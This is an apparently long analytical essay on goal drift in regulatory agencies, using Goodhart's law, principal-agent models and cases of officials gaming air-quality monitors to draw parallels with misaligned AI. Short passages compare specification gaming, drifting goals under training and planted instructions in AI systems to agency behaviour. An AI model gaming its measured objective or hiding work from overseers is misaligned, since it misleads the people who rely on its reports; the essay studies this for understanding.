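# Goal drift in regulatory agencies as evidence about misaligned optimizing institutions

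## What goal drift means for a public agency, and what would count as evidence

Goal drift in a regulatory agency is a shift over time in what the agency actually pursues, away from the purpose a legislature or government created it to serve. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied versions of it for decades, because governments give public bodies broad goals such as clean air and then judge them by whatever can be counted. AI researchers similarly worry that a system trained on a badly chosen objective will score well on it but do the wrong thing.

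Between 2 and 5 December 2017, a truck in Shizuishan, a city in north-western China, sprayed mist at the local environmental protection bureau, which had a national air-quality monitor on its roof. Mist washes particles out of the nearby air, which lowers the monitor's reading without improving the air in the rest of the city. The water froze on the walls, photographs of the ice-covered building spread online, and the authorities punished two officials, as Zheng reported in *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (2018).

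In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who has some freedom in carrying it out and knows things the principal does not. Here the national environment ministry is a principal and the city government is an agent. The mandate is the goal that a statute or other lawful instruction sets for the agent, in this case cleaner air. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, here the reading at the air monitor. An optimizer is a system whose behaviour some process selects or adjusts to score higher on an objective. A machine-learning model in training fits this definition well, while a city government fits it only in part. Its officials may be promoted on the basis of the monitor's readings, but they also have habits, loyalties and other work to do.

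Delegating power to an agency causes problems even before anyone sets a numerical target. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) asked whether elected officials, who have limited means of monitoring the agencies they empower, can make those agencies do what the officials intend. Political scientists use the term "bureaucratic drift" for the resulting departure of agency policy from what the enacting legislators intended.

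### Five things that go by the name of drift

The term "drift" is too broad. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, use "bureaucratic drift" to cover the effects of industry influence, officials' career ambitions and biases in how agencies decide, and they note that other scholars also include lack of effort. Anyone studying misaligned institutions has to separate these causes, because a ministry may fix one without addressing another.

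Specification gaming means satisfying the stated measure or rule in a way that fails its purpose. The objective stays fixed but was stated badly. Shizuishan is an example, since there is no sign in the story that anyone's aims changed that December.

In goal drift proper, the objective itself changes. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described one way this happens, which he called the displacement of goals (later writers call it goal displacement). An organisation needs reliable staff, so it drills them in its rules and ties their promotion and pensions to conformity. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires. Staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." When a case arises that the drafters of the rules didn't foresee, the official applies the rule and defeats its purpose, usually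 without noticing.

Merton's example is the United States naturalization bureau, which refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The law required five years' continuous residence, and the bureau held that Balchen had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition, on an American ship, to a base on land the United States had grounds to claim. The story illustrates goal drift well, but it is weak evidence. The bureau answered, reasonably, that it had no authority to declare Antarctic land American, and a single refusal cannot show a change over time.

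One practical way to tell displacement from gaming is to replace the measure with a better one. Officials who were gaming the old measure will switch to the new one, while those who have come to value the old routine for itself will carry on with it.

Slack is an agency's failure to put in effort, as distinct from effort towards a different goal. An agency that bases a safety rule on a weak study because its staff wanted less work has a slack problem, even if everyone there believes in safety.

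Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) insist on "the intent and action of the industry itself", because an industry can also profit from a rule through coincidence, through a mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. They ask anyone alleging capture for a model of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Much famous evidence doesn't meet this standard. In an often-quoted letter of 1892, for example, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client to keep the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator, because it would come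 round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence of what one interested lawyer predicted, not of what the commission did. Their nearest American example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until its abolition, but they find the proof of industry action insufficient even there.

Political redirection is a change in an agency's behaviour ordered by the people in charge of it. In 2026 the White House was trying to cut about two-thirds of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer lending, but a federal appeals court blocked the immediate cuts in June, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). If the cuts had gone through, the bureau would surely have brought fewer cases, and a researcher who had only the case counts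 could have mistaken the drop for slack or capture.

Specification gaming has the closest counterpart in AI systems, and the term comes from AI research. Goal drift proper also has a counterpart, in which further training or a long run of work shifts what a system pursues. Political redirection resembles a developer retraining a model or giving it new instructions, and complying is not in itself a failure by the model. Capture has a looser parallel, in which an outsider may plant instructions in text that a model reads. Slack has the weakest parallel, because the theory of slack assumes that officials give up leisure when they work harder.

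### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law underlies most specification gaming. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when policymakers start relying on it to steer the economy. Campbell's law is a harsher claim about social statistics: the more decisions depend on a number, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track.

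Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined the idea more exactly in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let *G*(*s*) be the value of the true goal in state of the world *s*, and *M*(*s*) the value of the proxy. The principal cannot observe *G*, so it accepts only states where *M* reaches some threshold *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization destroys the statistical relation between *M* and *G*. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

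The regressional variant requires only a noisy proxy. Suppose a ministry promotes the mayors whose cities report the largest falls in pollution. Each reported fall combines real improvement with luck, such as a windy winter, so *M* = *G* + noise. If improvement and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a city whose reported fall beats the average by 10 points has, in expectation, improved by 5 points more than average. This happens even if nobody cheats, and choosing another proxy would not prevent it unless that proxy were perfect.

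In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A labour inspectorate might find that, among offices making 100 to 200 visits per inspector a year, those with more visits have safer workplaces. If it then holds up an office that makes 900 as a model, it has chosen one where a visit lasts a few minutes. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extremes. Sixth Tone's *Officials Try to Water Down Air Pollution, Freeze Building* reports that Chinese authorities ordered air-quality apps in January 2017 to cap the index at 500. Above that level, the displayed number stays the same even if the smog gets worse.

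The causal variant arises when the principal's intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. Imagine a food-safety agency that notices fewer poisonings at restaurants with complete cleaning logs, because careful managers keep both good logs and clean kitchens. The agency then makes logs compulsory and hands out forms that take a minute to fill in. Every restaurant now has a complete log, but the careless managers clean no better than before.

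The adversarial variant involves an agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their notation, a reward changes the agent's goal from *G*<sub>A</sub> to *G*<sub>A</sub> + *M*, so the agent still wants everything it wanted before but also looks for any way to improve *M*, the principal's metric. In 2016, officials in Xi'an did this by using cotton to lower the readings of air sensors.

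Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law depends on what the agent wants. A gap between an agency's figures and its purpose is therefore poor evidence of gaming by itself, because honest staff using a noisy or overstretched measure would produce one too. Manheim and Garrabrant add that these effects matter more the harder someone optimizes the proxy, which is why they think AI is especially exposed to them.

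### Why a mandate is hard to pin down

To show that an agency has drifted, we need to know its original goal, and statutes often leave that unclear. Legislators who agree that something must be done about unsafe drugs, but disagree about what, can pass a vague law and leave the decision to an agency. Many mandates also contain competing goals. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson give the example of air pollution from power stations, where an agency and the body reviewing its rules may both want clean air and cheap electricity but weigh them differently. An agency that gives more weight to clean air than a judge would has not obviously drifted.

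It is also unclear whose agent an agency is. In the United States, Congress writes the statute, the president nominates the agency's head, courts can strike down its rules, and a White House office can delay them. These overseers also see different parts of the work. A court can check that an agency followed procedure and answered objections, but may be a poor judge of its science. The dispute over the consumer bureau shows how far overseers can disagree. By July 2026 a judge had put the bureau's layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, under an agreement between the bureau and its staff union (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The coalition that passed a law also loses its majority sooner or later, and an agency loyal to the old bargain may look disobedient to the new majority.

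The economist George Stigler, whose work founded the modern theory of capture, proposed ignoring a law's announced goals and deducing its intended effects from its actual ones. Taken literally, this makes drift impossible, because every effect an agency has counts as intended. Carpenter and Moss reject this kind of inference, citing the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests a more usable benchmark, the public interest as expressed in statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld when someone challenged them. If an industry helped write the statute, however, an agency can follow its mandate faithfully and still serve the public badly. Even so, the benchmark gives researchers a standard independent of the agency's conduct,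 which any study of drift needs.

### Four questions to put to every study

1. Is there an independent measure of the goal, one that the agency under judgment cannot influence?
2. Did behaviour follow the proxy where proxy and goal part?
3. Did the behaviour appear, or grow, when someone attached stakes to the proxy?
4. Can scarce resources, new orders or a disputed mandate explain it?

Independent measures such as satellite data can reveal effects that local figures miss. *Administrative Boundary Reforms and Firm Pollution in China* (2026) examines pollution after Chinese authorities redrew local boundaries. Satellite data showed nitrogen dioxide falling in the reformed places, which an official with figures for those places alone would have recorded as a success, but rising within 20 kilometres of them. Firms' emissions showed the same pattern, and a test of wind directions gave no sign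 that the wind had carried the pollution across.

An agency that pursues its goal and one that games its proxy behave alike when the same actions serve both, so evidence of goal drift has to come from cases where proxy and goal diverge. Air pollution control provides such cases because monitors cover only some places. *Spatiotemporal continuous estimates of daily 1-km PM2.5 from 2000 to present* (2022) shows China's hotspots of fine particles moving from city centres with monitors to rural areas with few. On polluted days in the Yangtze delta, urban counties were dirtier than rural ones in more than half of the comparisons in 2013, but cleaner in over 96 per cent by 2021. Officials who cared only about monitor readings would produce that pattern, but so would officials who cared about health and began where most people live. Distinguishing them would require comparing equally crowded places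 with and without monitors.

Knowing what officials stood to gain or lose helps establish their motive. When inspectors caught officials in two other Chinese provinces using mist cannons near air monitors, Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) noted that a high reading might have kept them from being promoted. This suggests a motive, but only after the fact. A better study would follow the same offices before and after a reward is introduced, or compare offices that face the reward with offices that do not. Even that study could mislead, because governments that attach stakes to a number often start checking it more closely, and closer checks reveal cheating that was already happening.

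Asking about other explanations rules out more accusations of goal drift than one might expect. An agency that inspects fewer factories may have lost a third of its inspectors, and one that stops enforcing a rule may be obeying a minister or waiting for a court. A case in Delhi remains unresolved. The Straits Times' *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a reporter watched a truck on a college campus spray water towards an air monitor. Officials replied that sprinkling goes on all over the city, which is true. Spraying is an official dust-control measure, and the government plans 2,524 new mist-spray installations, according to Verma's *Mist spray falls short in Delhi pollution fight* (2026). Standing orders would explain a truck on the road outside, but they are a weaker explanation for the ten-minute sessions the crew described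 inside the campus on each of four daily rounds. Records of how much water the trucks use beside monitors and on similar streets without them would do much to settle the question.

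## What economic models predict about agencies

Economists have tried to predict how an agency will depart from its mandate before looking at any agency's record. They start with what officials want and what the principal can see, then derive how officials will behave. Their predictions differ, which is useful to anyone looking for drift because different kinds of drift require different evidence to detect and different remedies. For example, an agency might do far too much of its assigned work, or only the part its principal can count.

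Much of this work belongs to public choice, a school that applies the economist's assumption of rational self-interest to politicians and officials. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) distinguish it from their own approach, positive political theory. They say public choice scholars distrust democracy and think of policy as something that interest groups buy. McNollgast think of government procedures as devices that elected officials design to get the policies they want.

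### The bureau that maximizes its budget

In the 1960s economics had no theory of what officials maximize. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that they maximize their bureau's total budget, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage and ease of management all rise with it. This doesn't require officials to be greedy, since even those who only want to make changes in the public interest need money to do it. Niskanen remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

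He also assumes that a bureau offers the legislature an entire programme for a set budget, to accept or reject as a whole, rather than charging by the unit and letting the buyer decide how many to buy, as a shop does. Since the legislature will accept any programme worth at least its price, the bureau can claim a budget equal to the full benefit of its work.

Suppose an agency tests drinking water, and let *Q* be the number of tests a year in thousands. The legislature values the first tests, on the riskiest supplies, at almost $100 each. Later tests are worth steadily less, so the marginal benefit in dollars is 100 − *Q*. Each test costs $60. More tests are worth doing until the marginal benefit falls to the cost, so the efficient output is where 100 − *Q* = 60, or *Q* = 40. The total benefit of *Q* thousand tests, in thousands of dollars, is 100*Q* − *Q*²/2. At *Q* = 40, the benefit is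 $3.2 million and the cost is $2.4 million, so the public gains $800,000.

The bureau wants a bigger budget than that. The legislature will pay up to the total benefit, and the bureau only has to cover its costs. Setting 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 equal to 60*Q* gives *Q* = 80. Benefit and cost are now both 4,800, and the surplus has fallen from 800 to 0. The last test costs $60 and is worth $20. The second 40,000 tests are worth less than they cost, and the loss on them cancels the gain from the first 40,000.

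The legislature accepts this because it does not know what a smaller programme would cost. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman writes that the bureau finds the largest output it can produce for just under its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of producing less. The water agency might report that 40,000 tests would cost $3.2 million when the true cost is $2.4 million, perhaps arguing that it has to staff the laboratory anyway. The smaller programme then looks no better than the large one.

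An auditor would find nothing wrong at this agency. Every test costs what it should, so, as Niskanen points out, a cost-effectiveness study would reveal no waste. The staff are also doing the work the statute requires. A bigger budget serves the public's interest up to 40,000 tests, but not beyond that.

The bureau wastes money when tests are cheap. At $40 a test, the efficient output is 60,000 tests and the budget would equal the cost at 120,000, but the legislature places no value on tests beyond the first 100,000. The bureau therefore stops at 100,000, with a budget of $5 million for work that could be done for $4 million. It has no reason to find out its minimum cost, let alone reveal it. Niskanen therefore expected bureaus to be careful with money if they were new or their costs had risen, and careless if they were older or faced a rapid rise in demand.

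The model makes falsifiable predictions. If the price of a test falls from $60 to $55, the efficient output rises from 40 to 45, but the bureau's output rises from 80 to 90. With constant unit costs, a bureau that is not already at its ceiling should therefore grow by twice as much as a competitive industry facing the same change. Niskanen suggested comparing public bodies with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, or public with private hospitals. He recognized that a bureau with private rivals may behave well because the legislature could turn to them, so the comparison is easiest to make where the model predicts the smallest difference. For a sole producer such as the Department of Defense, he could suggest only comparisons over time or with another jurisdiction. In his later book, he concluded less tentatively that most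 bureaus are too large, grow too fast and use too much capital.

Critics attacked the all-or-nothing offer. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objects that the result holds only for a bureau that can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the full value of each successive unit. Suppose instead that the water agency has to quote one price per test and the legislature then chooses how many to buy. At $60, the legislature buys 40,000 tests and the budget is $2.4 million. A lower price would not cover the cost, and a higher one would reduce the budget. At $70, for example, the legislature buys 30,000 tests and the budget falls to $2.1 million. An official who still wants the largest budget therefore quotes $60, and output is efficient.

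Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, treat the budget as the outcome of bargaining and find that an agency that maximizes its budget does not necessarily overproduce. They also find that competition and privatization, two of the remedies Niskanen favoured, do not necessarily help. They look for the causes of government growth in the legislature.

According to an archived set of graduate students' reading notes on Wikisum, Niskanen later changed the objective from the total budget to the discretionary budget, the difference between what Congress pays and what the output costs to produce. This changes the prediction. At 80,000 tests the discretionary budget is zero, so an official who wanted to maximize it would go back to 40,000 tests, still charge $3.2 million for them, and keep $800,000 for a comfortable office. The public loses as much as in the original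 version, but now because the agency spends more than it needs to on the right number of tests, rather than because it runs too many.

### The bureau that sheds its dull work

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy accepted that officials pursue their own interests but doubted that big budgets serve those interests. In work published from 1985 onwards, he argued that many people benefit from a larger budget, but someone has to lobby for it. A division head who spends a month lobbying the finance ministry will get only a small share of the gain, so each division head has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Niskanen wrote as though one person's wishes governed the whole bureau, whereas Dunleavy saw policy as the result of many officials' decisions, with those near the top having the most influence.

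Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials have little use for a large staff. They would rather work on interesting problems in a small, elite office close to ministers, without the risks of running a big operation. They therefore try to shape the bureau to suit themselves, keeping the policy advice and moving the routine work to separate agencies, contractors or community services.

For a regulator, this theory predicts almost the opposite of Niskanen's model. The heads of a factory inspectorate would keep writing the rules but hand inspections to private certifiers, even if their budget shrank as a result. It would count against the theory if senior officials with a free choice regularly fought to keep large field staffs, but cases of free choice are hard to find. Britain's Next Steps programme, which moved service delivery from ministries into executive agencies, fits the prediction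 well, but it was government policy, so political redirection could explain it equally well. Theory also can't settle whether officials earn more when their budgets grow, which researchers have studied using career records.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

George Stigler thought that what officials wanted hardly mattered. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that the state is "a potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in Shughart, *Regulation And Antitrust*). A government can fix prices, keep out new competitors or hand over money. Industries want these favours, and politicians supply them in return for support.

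Consumers have more votes than an industry, but they organise badly. Stigler explains this with the logic of collective action, an idea associated with the economist Mancur Olson. If a rule raises air fares by $5 for each of ten million passengers and divides the proceeds among five airlines, each airline gains $10 million and will gladly pay lawyers to defend the rule. Each passenger would save only $5 by defeating it, which is too little to justify an afternoon reading fare schedules.

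The theory, taken this far, suggests that a well-organised industry should get everything it asks for, which for a price regulator would mean the monopoly price. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into equations and found that the costs of using politics limit the winners' gains. His regulator seeks political support, *M*(*p*, π), which falls as the price *p* rises and rises with the industry's profit π. It raises the price until a small further increase would gain as much support from the industry as it would lose among consumers. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a slightly lower price costs the industry next to nothing and pleases every customer. A regulator who cares at all about consumers will therefore set the price below the monopoly level, and one who cares especially about producers will set it above the competitive level.

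A numerical example shows the compromise. Private firms sell a service that costs them $60 a unit, and at a price of *p* dollars consumers buy 100 − *p* thousand units. Competition would bring the price down to $60, where firms make no profit and consumers enjoy a surplus of $800,000. A monopolist would charge $80, earn $400,000 and leave consumers with a surplus of $200,000. Suppose each dollar of consumer surplus wins the regulator one unit of support and each dollar of profit wins 1.5. Then both prices yield 800,000 units. The regulator gets the most support, 900,000 units, at a price of $70, where profit is $300,000 and consumer surplus is $450,000. If consumers organised until their dollars counted as much as the firms', the regulator would lower the price to $60.

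The theory also implies that regulators gain most from intervening in competitive industries that want protection and in monopolies whose customers want relief. They have little reason to intervene in an industry whose price is already near 70. The theory would be less credible if regulated prices sat at one extreme even though both sides had political weight, or if prices didn't move when one side became better organised.

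Deregulation is an awkward case for these models. Moot (2004) contrasts the economic theories of regulation developed by Stigler, Peltzman and Richard Posner with the wave of deregulation that followed, which the political scientists Derthick and Quirk thought had restored confidence in American government. If industries had bought their regulation, it is hard to see why politicians took it away. The model of a support-seeking regulator offers one possible answer. Suppose the unit cost in the example rises to $90. Even a monopolist could then earn only 25, and the extra support that the regulator gets by departing from the competitive price shrinks from 100 to about 6, so the regulator loses very little by giving up control.

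But this flexibility makes the theory easy to abuse, because someone who chooses the political weights after seeing the price can explain any price from 60 to 80. A serious test has to estimate the weights from something other than the price, such as the two sides' membership or spending. A price of 70 would also not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that the industry did something to bring that price about.

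### Why a legislature may be unable to correct an agency

In Niskanen's model, the legislature lacks information. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, models legislators who can see exactly what the agency has done but cannot correct it because they disagree with one another.

In a simple example, the strictness of pollution policy is measured on a line that starts at 0, meaning no rules. The House of Representatives would most like 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each prefers policies nearer to its favourite. Before a law is passed, policy is at 0. The House will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is, and after bargaining all three agree on a statute at 5. They give the job of carrying it out to an agency whose staff would like 9.

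Suppose the agency sets policy at 8, which is the president's ideal. The House and Senate want to return it to 5, but a new law needs the president's signature, and the president will veto any change. (McCubbins and colleagues leave out the two-thirds vote that can override a veto.) Congress can't correct any other policy between 3 and 8 either, because any change would make at least one of the House, the Senate and the president worse off, and each can block a new law.

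If the agency set policy at 9, everyone would prefer something lower and a new law would pass. The president prefers 8 and would accept nothing below 7, which is as far from 8 as 9 is, so the new law would land between 7 and 8 rather than restore the original bargain. The agency does best to choose 8 in the first place. A larger departure would be easier to undo. With policy at 11, the president would accept anything down to 5, and the original bargain could be restored. An agency's drift is least likely to be reversed within the range over which its principals disagree.

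McCubbins and colleagues make the point in two dimensions: how strict pollution rules are, and how far they favour existing factories over new ones. An agency's departure from the agreed policy can break up the coalition that passed the law, because the committee that proposes bills finds a new partner and a former partner ends up worse off. Since no legislator can be sure of escaping such losses, all of them have a reason to bind the agency in advance. This result depends on the game being played only once. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated relationship can produce more complicated behaviour. A president who needs the Senate next year may well decide not to shelter an agency at 8 this year.

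Procedures are meant to stop an agency before it creates a new policy that somebody will defend. If the agency has to announce its plans, collect evidence and answer objections, the people the law was supposed to benefit can see what is coming and complain. McCubbins and colleagues call this a fire alarm, because politicians can wait for complaints instead of constantly monitoring the agency. Rules of standing determine who may bring a challenge, and burdens of proof determine what the agency has to show. Judges do some of the enforcement, because a court can strike down a policy without the president's agreement if nothing in the record supports it.

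Legislators take the details of agency procedure seriously. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave the new Environmental Protection Agency loose, informal procedures for making rules. In 1977 Congress required the agency to keep a more detailed written record and state more clearly what it intended and why.

The political scientist Bawn argued in 1995, according to Wikisum's summary, that Congress must trade off uncertainty about what an agency will do against uncertainty about which regulation is best. The more tightly legislators restrict an agency's procedures, the less they benefit from its expertise.

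Procedures may also help groups other than those Congress meant to benefit. Political scientists say Congress is "stacking the deck" when it designs procedures to favour its intended beneficiaries. If this works, an agency should respond most to those groups. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested this on a reform of how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pays doctors. The agency had to publish its proposals and take comments, and it responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to help. The comment procedure evidently did not work as the theory predicts, but Balla does not conclude that Congress had little influence over the agency, because Congress could have used other means.

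The model also undermines the use of congressional inactivity as evidence that agencies are out of control. Weingast and Moran observe in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that people who hold this view often point to the rarity of congressional hearings and the perfunctory way Congress handles appointments and budgets. In the example, Congress would be equally quiet about an agency that kept to 5 because it feared punishment and one that stayed at 8 under the president's protection, so one has to know where the policy is to tell them apart.

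### What happens when a ministry rewards the count

Standard incentive theory recommends paying people for results, yet most employers pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that most jobs contain several tasks, so rewarding one changes how people divide their attention among all of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and good writing. Some teachers also cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving pupils the answers to a state test.

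In a simple model, a factory inspector has ten hours to divide between the number of inspections, *x*, and their depth, *y*. Each hour produces one unit of either, so *x* + *y* = 10. The value of the work is *x* times *y*, because many shallow inspections find little and one exhaustive inspection leaves every other factory unchecked. The best division is five and five, with a value of 25. The ministry can count inspections but cannot observe their depth. An inspector on a fixed salary who has no preference about the division will follow instructions and choose five and five.

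Now the ministry adds a bonus for each inspection. Every hour the inspector moves from depth to number earns more money for no extra effort. Suppose the inspector still needs one hour of real examination to have anything to put in the reports. The number of inspections rises from 5 to 9, an 80 per cent improvement in the ministry's statistics, but depth falls from 5 to 1 and the value of the work falls from 25 to 9.

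A smaller bonus would not help. As long as an hour is equally tiring wherever the inspector spends it, one dollar per inspection shifts as many hours as a hundred dollars would. Without the one-hour minimum, the inspector would do ten worthless inspections with no depth. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general point for a builder renovating a house, where the owner can measure the builder's punctuality but not the builder's care and courtesy. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

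When the tasks compete less completely, some reward may be worth having. Let pay be a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. If both tasks receive some effort, the best α is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the principal's gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly effort on each task becomes harder to supply, and *C*₁₂ describes how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other. In the denominator, *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. Both reduce the best bonus. The numerator is the gain from more measured work minus the loss from the unmeasured work it displaces. When the inspector spends five hours on each task, an extra hour on either adds 5 but takes an hour from the other, so the numerator is 5 − 5 and the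 best bonus is zero. If frequent visits taught the inspector where to look, *C*₁₂ would be negative and a bonus would make sense.

The case for weak incentives depends on people being willing to work for a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers get some enjoyment from work, up to a limit. In a slack inspectorate, salaried staff might work only four of their ten hours, two on the number of inspections and two on their depth, which gives their work a value of 4 (2 × 2). If a bonus gets them to work all ten hours, the value rises to 9, even if they spend nine hours on number and only one on depth. The same bonus lowered the value of a conscientious inspectorate's work, but the number of inspections rises in both cases.

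Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and attach stronger incentives to the first. An inspectorate that wants strong incentives might therefore pay one team for each licence it checks and keep its accident investigators on salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also casts doubt on one of Niskanen's proposed reforms, which was to cut the pay of a bureau's top officials as its budget rose for a given output. Unless the measure of output included quality, the officials could earn more by cutting quality to save money.

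The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Electronics firms more often employed their own sales staff, instead of outside agents, when managers thought individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus, while franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of sales. These contracts fit the theory, but they do not show what happens when a government ties a reward to a count. Showing that requires measuring the depth of inspections as well as their number, using a source the inspectors do not control. Formal models of AI systems with incomplete objectives also involve rewards that cover only some of what matters.

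### Working for the overseer's eye

Agencies that receive no bonuses can still do work just to impress, because somebody has to approve what they do. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency proposes a rule and an overseer, such as a court or the White House office that reviews regulations, can only accept or block it. The overseer can see the written record but not all the work behind the rule, such as informal consultation. Both sides want a better rule, although they may disagree about how good it must be to improve on the status quo, and only the agency has to do the work.

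Suppose the quality of a rule is 8(√*o* + √*u*), where *o* and *u* are hundreds of hours of observable and unobservable work, and the agency's cost is (*o* + *u*)². Left to itself, the agency spends 100 hours on each, for a quality of 16 and a cost of 4. Now suppose the overseer will block any rule with a quality below about 19.5. The overseer disregards promises about unobservable work, so the agency has to persuade it with observable work. The agency raises observable work to 375 hours and cuts unobservable work to 25, because the cost of each extra hour rises with the total. The overseer anticipates the cut and approves the rule at a quality of about 19.5. The same 400 hours, divided evenly, would have produced a quality of about 22.6.

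The overseer still gets a better rule than it would without the power to block. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that whenever oversight constrains the agency in this way, quality rises but the agency misdirects some of its effort. The result is less severe than the inspector's fall from 25 to 9 because this agency cares about quality for its own sake. It never entirely abandons the work the overseer can't see, and oversight increases its total effort.

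The distortion can also keep the agency from proposing a good rule. The agency gets only 3.5 from the approved rule after its costs, so it will not propose a rule if it values the status quo at 5. If it could commit to 320 hours of work, evenly divided, the resulting rule would be worth 20.2 to the overseer and 10 to the agency after costs. Both would prefer that rule to no rule, but the agency cannot credibly promise to do work that nobody can check.

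In this model, the agency has no reason to be secretive, because each kind of work it can reveal lets it win approval with less effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend overseers with more expertise and easier ways of disclosing information, and see little to gain from forcing disclosure. Their conclusions hold only where the agency and overseer share basic values. They warn that their analysis may not apply to an agency that mainly pursues goals the overseer finds objectionable, where secrecy would be a much greater concern.

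Whether this kind of oversight benefits society depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency puts in too little effort, society gains from an overseer who is more sceptical of new rules than society is, as long as the agency does not stop trying. If the agency's preferences have drifted and its effort uses resources that society needs elsewhere, one of two cruder options, leaving the agency alone or forbidding it to regulate, works at least as well as a veto.

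### Observations that would count against each model

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen | The bureau produces more than is efficient, and output responds too strongly when costs fall | Output no higher than an efficient supplier's, where the bureau has no rivals and makes all-or-nothing offers |
| Dunleavy | Senior officials keep policy work and shed routine operations, even at the cost of budget | Senior officials with a free choice keep large operational staffs |
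| Stigler and Peltzman | Organized groups gain, and the regulated price settles between the competitive and monopoly levels | Prices do not move when producers or consumers become better organized |
| McCubbins and colleagues | An agency can drift within the range of its principals' disagreement unless procedures stop it | Legislators regularly restore the original policy after such drift, over the objections of a player with a veto |
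| Holmstrom and Milgrom | A reward for the measured task draws effort from competing tasks that nobody measures | The count rises and an independent measure of depth holds steady, with no increase in total effort |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson | Stricter review produces more visible work, less unseen work and better rules among those that pass | Unseen work does not fall under stricter review, or the approved rules get worse |

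## Pollution monitoring, where the reading can be checked against the pollution

Most of these predictions are hard to test because the work an agency neglects is usually work that nobody measures. Pollution is an exception, because researchers can compare the pollution that counts towards an official's record with pollution that doesn't. Satellites can measure pollution in places and on days that official monitors miss, and a river monitor detects only pollution from upstream.

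The satellite instrument used in the main American study measures haze through the whole column of air, in squares ten kilometres wide, at about 10:30 in the morning. A ground monitor typically averages the pollution at one spot over 24 hours. Satellite data are therefore good for comparing the same place on different days, but poor for deciding whether a particular town has broken a legal limit.

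### The one-day-in-six schedule in the United States

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors. Each year the EPA determines which counties meet the limits. A company that wants to add a factory in a failing county must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs, and if the county keeps failing, the EPA can block almost any highway project there.

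Many particle monitors collect dust on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It let many sites run every sixth day and published the calendar in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Haze was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. On average it was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. The working week can't explain this, because monitoring days on a six-day cycle fall equally often on each day of the week, and no obvious weather pattern repeats every six days.

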